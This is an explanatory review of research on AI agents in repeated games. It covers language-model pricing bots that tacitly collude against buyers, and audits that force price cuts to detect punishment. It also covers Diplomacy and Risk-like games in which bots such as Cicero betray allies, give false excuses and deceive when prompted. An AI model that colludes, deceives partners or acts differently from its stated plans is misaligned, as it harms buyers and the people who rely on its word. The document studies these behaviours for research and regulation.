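The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, 4 cents above cost. But at that price each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so a firm would have little reason to keep the instruction. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that a regulator could check whether it had. In *Institutional AI*'s quantity-setting experiments, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement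 mechanism did. One possible reason for the conflicting results is that an agent may not recognise leaving an expensive product line as collusion.

Milder instructions can also fail to lower prices. Fish and colleagues added a statement to a version of the sales-focused prompt saying that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues did lower prices by making agents impatient, but they used a discount factor of 0, which tells an agent to ignore the future. Asking the model about its intentions is no safeguard either. When Fish and colleagues asked, ChatGPT said it would not lead a seller into collusion.

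Limiting what agents see had a large effect in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. In the market with differentiated products, high prices destroyed 12.9% of the total gains from trade available under competition. Giving the agents summaries, hiding rivals' prices and having them make decisions less often cut this loss to 0.8%. That result came from two identical agents, however, and in mixed markets a rival that charges high prices can undo much of the benefit.

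### Simple markets, few sellers and fragile prompts

Most of these experiments use the same demand formula or a close variant, with fixed costs and one product per seller. Real sellers run out of stock, launch new products and face customers who compare only a few offers. However, Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when demand varied slightly at random and when products differed in quality.

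None of the markets had more than five sellers, and Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell sharply when there were more than three. No new sellers entered during the experiments, although high profits would attract them in many real markets. The experiments also had few runs, partly because the models are slow. A full 1,000-round run took Keppo and colleagues two to three days.

These results also depend on prompts and models that firms may never use. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 agents' prices from about halfway to the cartel level to roughly the full cartel level, and two patient agents charged $1.80 with one model and $2.31 with another. Lee expects the ranking of models to go out of date as companies release new ones. Estimating how much a particular pricing agent would raise prices therefore requires testing it, with its actual prompt and data, against the rivals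 it is likely to face.

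## Tests of whether rivals punish a bot that undercuts

A high price alone doesn't show whether two bots avoid price cuts to prevent retaliation, add a fixed markup to their costs, or haven't learned that undercutting would be profitable. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) illustrates this with a model that rules out every channel for explicit or tacit collusion but still repeatedly produces collusive prices.

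To tell these causes apart, researchers need to see what happens after a price cut. In a settled market, they usually have to force one. Calvano and colleagues did this with Q-learning bots. Tran and Yu developed the method into an audit that also works for language models, whose replies vary randomly.

### Copying the market and forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu let two agents play until the market has a history, then copy the whole market, including the agents' records and notes. In one copy, they make an agent deviate for a single round, for example by cutting its price by 10%. They leave the other copy undisturbed. After several more rounds, they compare the rival's behaviour in the two copies.

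Two copies of a language model could behave differently by chance, so the researchers used the same random numbers in both, for the models' replies and the noise traders' orders. When they ran two copies without a deviation, the rivals' orders were identical in 94–98% of cases for a model on their own servers. For a model accessed through OpenAI's service, which reproduces random draws less reliably, the figure was 23–45%. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but doesn't bias them.

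Suppose two bots each charge $1.81 and earn $328 per 1,000 potential customers. One bot is forced to charge $1.63 for one round, which earns it $367, a gain of $39, and then returns to $1.81. Whether the cut is profitable overall depends on what the rival charges in the next round. The table uses the market's demand formula and a discount factor of 0.95, and assumes the rival also returns to $1.81 after that round.

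| Rival's next price | Deviator's profit in that round | Overall result of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| $1.81 (no response) | $328 | +$39 |
| $1.73 (43% of the cut) | $286 | about $0 |
| $1.63 (full match) | $230 | −$54 |

The middle row matters because even a seller that isn't punishing anyone will match part of a rival's price cut. When a rival cuts its price, the price that maximises the seller's current profit also falls, by 29–44% of the cut in most of these experiments. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is stronger than that and the price cut is unprofitable. By this test, a bot that only copies prices can enforce a cartel.

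An unprofitable price cut alone doesn't show that rivals punish undercutting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports tests of forced cuts against a newer type of learning algorithm. After 50,000 rounds of training, 36% of the cuts were unprofitable, and most of the others gained 1% or less. But about 41% had been unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little collusion to defend.

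### Placebos, changes of scale and known punishers

Tran and Yu also test agents that cannot collude, such as a trader with no rival or a seller told that only the current round counts. These placebo tests cast doubt on the evidence of punishment that Fish and colleagues found in GPT-4 agents' slight responses to each other's prices. An OpenAI model told to ignore future profit showed the same statistical pattern, twice as strongly.

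Another check changes the units. If every cost and price is ten times higher, customers behave as before and an equilibrium keeps the same index value. But the index for a bot that always adds 50 cents to its cost falls from 0.06 to −0.94. The bot charges $1.50 in the original market, close to the competitive price, and $10.50 in the rescaled market, where the competitive price is $14.73.

The equivalent change in trading is to increase the volume of noise trading, and informed traders should respond by placing proportionally larger orders. Two agents based on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, hardly changed their orders when the volume quadrupled. Their index rose from −5.10, which is far more aggressive than competition, to 1.37, which is more restrained than a cartel. A researcher who looked at only one of these markets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the agents.

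The researchers also tested whether the audit detects punishment where it is known to exist. They told Qwen3-8B sellers to charge the cartel price and answer any cut with a round at the competitive price. The rival then lowered its price by $1.72 for every dollar of the forced cut, and the cut lost money. Traders with similar instructions also responded when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total order flow, noise kept setting off punishments, and they didn't respond measurably to real deviations.

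### Q-learning bots also punish price rises

When Tran and Yu forced a rival to cut its price in the pricing game, Q-learners lowered their own price 1.3 times as far, and the cut lost the rival money. The Q-learners reacted almost identically when the rival was forced to raise its price, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. A cartel would have no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more.

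Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing bots and argue that the bots don't really enforce high prices. They confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs. But when they calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each bot's fixed pricing rule, it earned on average 17.5% more than the bot's partner was earning, and the partners had never discovered it.

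Calvano and colleagues put the average shortfall at only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check missed the gain because it considered one price change at a time, and the best plan may involve several in a row. Their shorter training explains part of the difference, since their figure fell to 10.4% in five pairs that they trained until behaviour was stable.

The trained bots also played against a scripted seller that used a grim trigger, meaning it stopped cooperating for good once a bot undercut it. Within four rounds, 77% of the bots had done so. The bots had therefore learned to deter a brief price cut by their usual partner, but not to recognise a threat from a new one. A rival that knew their pricing rule could exploit them, although real competitors would rarely know it.

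Other simulations that forced a bot to cut its price have given mixed results. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), a Q-learner that undercut by the smallest possible step kept 81% of its profit when demand was low and 91% when it was high. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), rivals punished and then forgave in one scenario, responded unevenly in another and showed no clear punishment in a third.

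In Tran and Yu's version of Kyle's market, Q-learners traded less than they would have under competition, but they did not react when a rival traded more. That rival gained an extra 23% of a round's competitive profit. Bots that ignored the future traded even less, which fits over-pruning and rules out fear of punishment as the reason for the restraint. When there was very little noise, the other bots did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. Dou and colleagues had found clearer punishment in such a market.

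### What language models learn from their training rivals

Tran and Yu next used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters. The model plays the same situation eight times, and training then makes it more likely to give the replies that earned more than the average of the eight. If all eight replies are the same, the model learns nothing from them.

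Before training, the model typically charged $8.60, far too much to be profitable, and ignored its rival. The researchers trained separate versions against different rivals, then paired each version with a copy of itself. The table shows what happened after a forced 10% price cut, with gains measured over nine rounds, per 1,000 potential customers.

| Training rival | Price between copies | Response per dollar of the cut | Deviator's gain |
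|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | $1.50 | $0.00 | −$19 |
| Tit-for-tat | $2.00 | $0.00 | +$88 |
| A cheater (first of nine runs) | $2.00 | $1.00 | −$40 |

In self-play, the model learned to set its price 50 cents above cost. The cut lost money only because $1.50 was already close to the competitive price. The copy it trained against never undercut systematically, so the model had no reason during training to watch its rival. In trading, self-play similarly taught the model to order a number of units equal to the asset value given in its prompt. With plenty of noise trading, this happened to earn as much as a cartel would, but the model placed the same orders when it had no rival.

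Trained against a tit-for-tat rival, the model learned that cutting its price was unprofitable. But the rival never cut first, and the model never learned to respond to a cut. When two copies of the model played each other, both charged $2.00, and either could have undercut the other without being punished. All three training runs ended this way.

The cheater undercut the cartel price by 10–25% in about half of all rounds. The model could stop this for ten rounds by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 10 cents less than both the competitive price and the cheater's price. It learned to match the cheater's last price instead. Matching was immediately profitable because the cheater usually went back to a higher price. Two copies of this model therefore played tit-for-tat, and each punished the other's cuts as a by-product.

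The copies kept their prices high in seven of the nine runs, and in the other two they undercut each other until they charged cost or less. In the seven high-price runs, they always matched a 10% cut in full, but the cut lost the deviator money in only four. In the other three, the copies took turns charging the low price. The deviator gained $88 in a round when it was cheaper and lost $97 in a round when its rival was. If this alternation continued forever, the cut would be unprofitable only with a discount factor above 0.91. The measurement used 0.95 but stopped after nine rounds, which could include five gains and only four losses, so the number of runs in which the cut lost money depends partly on when the measurement stopped.

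Even the successful enforcement was weak. The copies charged more than the cartel price of $1.925, so a price cut of up to 5% was generally profitable even when the rival matched it, although cuts of 20% lost money.

The language model failed to learn to start price wars because it hardly ever tried one, only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start them in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into a tenth of the language model's responses, it learned to start them in all four runs, but in three it did so only in situations like the ones where the researchers had inserted them.

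### Prompted models rarely punish

Tran and Yu also audited thirteen language models that acted on a prompt, without training in the market. None of the traders punished deviations unless told to. Traders without such instructions, including some trained models, showed a significant response in only 2 of 140 tests, about as many as chance would produce.

Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for undercutting. It matched a 10% price cut in full, while a seller maximising current profit would have matched 37% of it. It wrote "match the cut immediately next round" in some of its plans. Yet only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

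The researchers then restored one of those two sessions with its prices and written plans intact, but changed one sentence in the prompt to make current profit the goal. GPT-5.2 now followed only 40% of the cut, about what would maximise its profit for the round. The change was enough to stop the punishment, so the plan alone had not produced it. Other models' notes were even less reliable evidence of how they would act. Openly available models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but never retaliated.

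### Whether the cause of a high price matters

The copies trained against tit-for-tat (the deterred models) and those trained against the cheater (the matching models) both charged $2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The two types could not be told apart from their price histories because the prices hardly ever moved. When Tran and Yu put one model of each type in the same market, both again charged $2.00. When the deterred model was forced to cut its price, it lost $109 because the matching model matched the cut. When the matching model was forced to cut its price, it gained $89 because the deterred model did not respond.

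The difference affects which remedy is likely to work. A new seller could undercut two deterred models without retaliation, and buyers would benefit while it did. It would gain less against models that match cuts, and might give up. If the high price comes from a habit or a misreading of the market, changing the prompt or the training may be enough. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that swapping partners between trained pairs of Q-learners cut the price index from 0.67 to 0.13, provided the bots had stopped learning. Calvano and colleagues showed that bots that keep learning can rebuild much of their coordination.

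Keppo and colleagues disagree, arguing that high prices harm buyers regardless of what causes them. They point out that nobody can verify how human executives reason either, and that enforcement against tacit collusion targets conduct. They consider measuring outcomes the only feasible way to diagnose collusion at present, because language models are opaque.

An authority that wants to know whether buyers overpay should look at prices. But it can also test conduct by forcing an agent to cut its price and observing how rivals respond, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model's reasoning. The test requires a copy of the agent and a market to run it in. A live market can't be copied, so Tran and Yu suggest using a replica, or comparing deviations across similar real markets, which would give less precise results.

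Their findings about particular agents are much less secure than the method. They studied one pricing game and one trading game, and the models they trained had at most 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 was the only leading model they tested at high reasoning effort, and they tested no other developer's leading models. A test that deviates for only one round can also miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. Enforcement appeared in four of nine training runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%.

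## Diplomacy bots trained to play with people

In a market, sellers can respond to a price cut only by changing their own prices. A betrayed Diplomacy player has more options, such as refusing further deals or attacking the traitor.

Early Diplomacy bots followed handwritten rules. From 2002 some could negotiate in an artificial language with a fixed vocabulary, but they played far worse than people. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) credits DipNet, a 2019 neural network trained on records of human games, with starting the line of bots that could compete with people. DipNet could not send messages, but in 2022 DeepMind and Meta published bots that could negotiate.

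### Bots that make deals and bots that break them

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, gave DeepMind's silent bots two ways to make deals about the next turn:

- **Mutual Proposal:** The only deal available to a pair is peace, which forbids both players to attack each other's units, enter each other's supply centres or help anyone else do so. It takes effect if both propose it.
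- **Propose-Choose:** A deal lists every order that both players will give. Each bot can offer one deal to each rival, then picks a single deal from all those it has made or received. Two bots have a deal only if they pick the same one, so a bot that asks for too much tends to lose its partner to a better offer.

To value a deal, a bot simulates the next turn with and without it and estimates how each player's chance of winning would change. It looks for the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains, a rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining. For example, the bot would choose a deal that adds 3 percentage points to each player's chances over one that adds 4 to one player's and 2 to the other's, because 3 × 3 is more than 4 × 2.

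At first, the software made deals binding. Bots that could negotiate won up to 56% more often than silent bots under the Mutual Proposal protocol, and up to 2.49 times as often under the Propose-Choose protocol.

The researchers then allowed bots to break their deals. The more sophisticated of these "deviators" assumed that its partner would keep the deal and chose its best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as bots that always kept their deals.

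Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. One was to refuse all deals with a deviator for the rest of the game. The other was to become a sanctioning agent, which picks moves that maximise

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

With α set to 1, a sanctioning agent will give up one percentage point of its own chance of winning if this lowers the deviator's by more than one. Refusing deals shrank the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked better, and when sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won much more often than deviators.

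Those deviators broke a deal whenever they expected even a slight gain, so they provoked sanctions early. Kramár and colleagues designed a more patient one, the learned deviator. It keeps every deal until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and its rivals are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six sanctioning agents.

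| Learned deviator against six sanctioning agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Deals kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The learned deviator's remaining advantage is tiny. If every game had a winner, it would win about 14.5% of games under Mutual Proposal, and each sanctioning agent would win about 14.3%. The deviator has a high win rate after a betrayal, but it waits until its rivals are weak, so that rate doesn't show that betrayal wins games. The timing fits the theory that punishment within a single game becomes less effective as the end approaches.

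Sanctions partly replaced the outside enforcer that Hughes and colleagues had relied on. However, Kramár and colleagues programmed the agents to punish, and punishing also harms the punisher. They found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, since its members may do better by breaking deals themselves or by no longer punishing. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen cooperation.

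### Why practice against copies is not enough

DeepMind tested its negotiators only against other bots. Self-play, in which a bot practices against copies of itself, can make it strong at two-player games such as chess. But allies have to share conventions, and self-play may produce conventions that no person uses. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a bot that learned to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not end up using English.

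The problem arises even without messages, because players also signal their intentions through moves. Meta's earlier bot DORA learned entirely from self-play and was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it did well against copies of itself but poorly against other opponents.

Meta's next bot, Diplodocus, also trained by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human play. Each simulated player maximises

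expected score − λ × distance from human play

The distance compares the player's move probabilities with those of a network that imitates people. The weight λ sets how much the distance matters. If the other players' moves are fixed, the best probability for each move is proportional to

human probability × exp(expected score / λ)

Suppose people in some position attack 10% of the time and otherwise hold back, but attacking earns 30% of the points on average and holding back only 25%. With λ at 0.1, a simulated player attacks 15% of the time, which is still close to the human rate. With λ at 0.01, it attacks 94% of the time. Diplodocus treated its rivals as a mixture of types with different values of λ, so it expected fairly human play from them. After the first turn, it used a very low value for its own moves, so it played nearly the best move it could find.

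Bakhtin and colleagues tested the bots in 200 games without messages, each with one bot and six people. The 62 people knew that a bot was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with 14% for an average player. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, while DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Each bot played only 50 games, too few to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is unlikely to be due to chance.

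Three experts then judged the bots' moves without knowing which bot had made them. Each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

Diplodocus could still turn on a player who trusted it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes one such game in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. The bot moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players often treat as an act of war, but then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical reason. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

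Zijlstra interpreted the signals as a deliberate part of the attack, but they may not have been. Training rewarded the bot for gaining territory, so it could have learned that such moves lead to good positions without representing what the other player believes. We also can't tell from one remembered game how often this happened.

### How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero added free conversation in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system that combines a planner with a language model:

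1. A network that imitates people predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions towards moves that would benefit each player, with a penalty for straying from human play, as in Diplodocus. It then chooses a strong reply for Cicero.
3. Before writing to a player, Cicero selects a move for that player too. It considers only moves that the player is likely to make, and takes the one that is best for Cicero.
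4. The language model writes a message that fits both planned moves, which the researchers call an intent.
5. Filters reject messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would reduce Cicero's expected score.

Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

The language model learned from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games. Players had not recorded their intentions, so a second model labelled each message with the moves it implied. Lies would have corrupted these labels, so the team estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" and removed the highest-scoring 5% of turns from the second model's training data (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). In an expert review of 126 game situations, giving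 the language model intents raised the share of messages consistent with Cicero's plan from 83% to 93%, before any message filtering.

When another player sends a message, Cicero takes into account what people usually do after such a message and whether keeping the promise would benefit the sender. It doesn't try to classify the message as true or false. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England will withdraw and pulls back too. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero prepares for an attack. If England accepts on condition that France leave two important provinces undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

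Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta didn't tell opponents that they were facing a bot. One reason, according to Brown and colleagues, is that some people in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the bot to attack it.

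### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Andrew Goff, a leading player who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*). He said it learned not to volunteer information but usually gave honest answers to specific questions. Mike Lewis of Meta tweeted that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes "changes its mind" (quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*).

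Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception*, using records of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero had made the plan before it reassured England. They also found that Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed that Germany attack England. In another exchange, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

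*We need to talk about Cicero* points out that even the North Sea messages could each have matched Cicero's plan when it sent them, because it replanned after every message. The essay rejects this as a defence, since an ally can't rely on an intention that may change within seconds.

Cicero's design explains several of these cases. Its planner chose moves only for the current turn, while the later moves in an intent came from a model that imitated people. A promise about next year therefore reflected what a person might plan in that position, and Cicero had not committed to it. An excuse about a phone call did not correspond to any planned move. The filter for messages that contradicted the intent caught only 65% of them in a test.

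According to Zijlstra, when Cicero planned to attack a player, an honest message could reveal the plan, so the filters rejected every candidate message and Cicero stopped replying. If it still planned to work with a player it had annoyed, it often opened the next round of talks by apologising for not seeing their message in time. The player often accepted this and continued to cooperate. Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned the excuse from human players, who often write something similar after a silence.

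Cicero's messages were often honest about its immediate moves, but it broke understandings while allies relied on them and gave false reasons afterwards. That is betrayal in the ordinary sense, whether or not it was part of the planner's strategy when the alliance began. A few striking transcripts can't show how often this happened, or whether human players did it more often.

### Tactics or persuasion

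Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured both broken promises and persuasion in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the other seats. The people knew that some opponents were bots. Before each round of negotiation, they entered their planned moves, and they marked their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies. Software compared the moves players discussed with the moves they made. It counted persuasion as successful if a player adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

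| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken promise | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on deception is weaker than the table suggests. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game and a person about 107, so its lower rate per message partly reflects how much it wrote. The software detected about 1.3 broken promises per game by each Cicero player and 1.4 by each human player. About half the detections were false alarms. The software also checked only specific moves, so it could miss false promises of alliance, which were among critics' main accusations against Cicero.

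The persuasion measure was more accurate, with 81% of detections correct. But people could usually tell which opponents were bots by the end of a game, so they may have rejected some of Cicero's suggestions because they distrusted bots, even if the same words from a person would have persuaded them.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. For each of the seven countries, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0.

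To test whether messages contributed to this strength, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, four copies could not send messages, and the other three sent either normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The better of the first two gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, which was within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

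DeepMind's bots, by contrast, gained a lot from negotiation. Their deals specified exact orders, and in the first experiments neither side could break them, whereas a message to Cicero only changes its predictions. Copies of Cicero may also predict one another well enough without talking, so the result doesn't show that messages were useless with people, who may refuse to cooperate with a silent neighbour. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed further games against people in which Cicero could send only messages about moves, which would test more directly whether its messages help.

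In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, attributes Cicero's success to having seen many games and knowing "what moves to make". The evidence supports him on tactics, but it is still unclear how much Cicero's conversation added.

### What people reveal that copies cannot

Cicero needed a specially trained language model, a separate planner and a large archive of human games. Researchers have since moved on from Cicero and Diplodocus to general-purpose language models, which can play from written instructions. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how these models and people negotiate. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to detect deceptive offers.

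Self-play is still better for measuring small effects. DeepMind could run over 40,000 games for each setting of its learned deviator, enough to detect an advantage of 1–2%. Meta's 40 games with Cicero were too few to detect one that small. But self-play can't show whether other players would understand a bot's habits, and DORA's weakness appeared only when it faced different opponents.

Matches with people also show how human players treat a player they believe is a bot. In games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. They suspected that 14% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they caught only 5 of the 45 lies that people told one another.

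## Language models in games of alliance and betrayal

General-purpose language models play from written instructions, so researchers can change one sentence in a prompt and see how it affects alliances. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simplified relative of the board game Risk for this kind of test in *Cooperate to Compete*. They wanted a game that depends more on dealing with other players and less on planning moves than Diplomacy does. They ran 1,136 games with more than 16,000 private negotiations.

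Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten of these form four regions, one in each corner of the map, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement. Each player's secret objective is to conquer two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Only two such pairs exist, so any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones. Players see only their own territories and the ones next to them.

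On each turn a player adds troops and may attack neighbours, with dice deciding the result. The player may also open one private negotiation of up to eight messages, though nothing enforces a deal. In addition, the player may place up to two support troops on a rival's territory. Support troops can't go on a player's own territory, so the only downside of giving them away is that they strengthen a rival.

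In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance to get Blue's support, then attacked Blue and won.

### People against models

Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with a model in the person's place. They either drew that model at random from a pool of six or used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six.

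| | People | Randomly drawn models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
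| Negotiations in which the player deceived | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

Four equally strong players would each win 25% of games. People did much better than that, partly because three of the six models were weak. In an estimate that adjusts for opponents' strength, people were about level with the three best models.

People bargained harder than the models. They received more than five times as many promises of support as they gave, while the models gave more than they received. O'Neill and colleagues put the rate at which people closed deals at 73.5% in their introduction and detailed results, but at 83.5% in another passage. Both figures are well below the models' rates.

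The paper's summary also describes people as significantly less reliable partners than language models, but the evidence supports this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People and the randomly drawn models differed by less than five percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Gemini deceived more often than the average model but also kept more of its agreements. An agent can mislead a partner about its objective and still do everything it promised, so counting broken promises misses much of the deception in these games.

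### Prompts that change how a model negotiates

O'Neill and colleagues then changed how one randomly drawn model played, in 162 starting positions, to see which habits helped it win.

| Change | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Barred from negotiating | 12.3% | – | – |
| Told to stay with one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
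| Told to propose deals in its own favour | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Told to seek support troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

The player that could not negotiate faced three rivals that could, so its low win rate shows that being left out of negotiation is a disadvantage. It doesn't show that negotiation helps the players as a group, because one of the four wins with or without it.

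Agents told to stay with one partner became more honest and reliable but won less often. The drop in wins could be due to chance, but it fits the theory that loyalty is less beneficial when the game ends as soon as one ally wins.

The deception prompt quadrupled the rate of deception but lowered the share of agreements kept by only eight percentage points, so much of the extra deception must have taken forms other than breaking agreements. For example, the prompt suggested convincing other players that actions benefiting the agent were also in their interest. The measured increase may overstate the real one, because GPT-5.2 judged deception with access to the agent's private reasons, and an agent told to deceive may write about deception more.

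The agents with this prompt won about 53 games instead of 36. Chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 60 attempts, and the researchers tried five changes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit also depends on the opponents, because if all four players had the same prompt, their average win rate would be 25% again.

### Diplomacy without special training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets almost any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. The software describes the board in text and lists every legal move. In the standard test, the model under study plays 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an openly available model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher.

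Small models played too passively at first. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times, making the language more aggressive each time. In the last version, they told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards" and that holding meant a "0% win rate". Mistral-Small then held only 24.1% of the time. With the same prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three.

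The first rewrite had already told the model to support its own attacks before its allies' attacks. A model's apparent loyalty or ruthlessness can therefore reflect how the designer explained the game. Better tactics also explain some of the improvement, since more of the attempted moves succeeded with each rewrite.

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify France's promises and check them against its next orders. Over eight games per model, the share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It varied even more by type of promise:

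| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand strategic cost and break the promises that would restrict them most. A simpler explanation is that doing nothing keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to attack. Some of the "betrayals" were also probably mistakes, since a support order has to match the supported unit's move exactly, and the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid in the standard test. The rates of broken promises can't be compared with the rate Wongkamjan and colleagues found for Cicero, which was a share of all messages.

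### Friends that hold a player back

OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2 were the two strongest players in the standard test. Other powers usually trusted a player less as it grew, but o3 stayed on good terms with them even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory, so they ran the test again without messages.

The score adds the number of supply centres to the year in which the game ends for the player, with a bonus for winning early. With messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Without messages, o3 won by 3.1 points, roughly the value of three supply centres.

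This fits the idea that friendship restrained o3, but the gap would also have widened if Kimi-K2 had relied on negotiation to make up for weaker tactics. Showing that o3 held back would require comparing its own scores with and without messages, and checking whether it passed up chances to attack friends.

### What persuades a language model

Duffy and colleagues also set up a position in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by one particular method. They tried each method 20 times with each of three models playing Turkey. Mistral-Small played the other powers.

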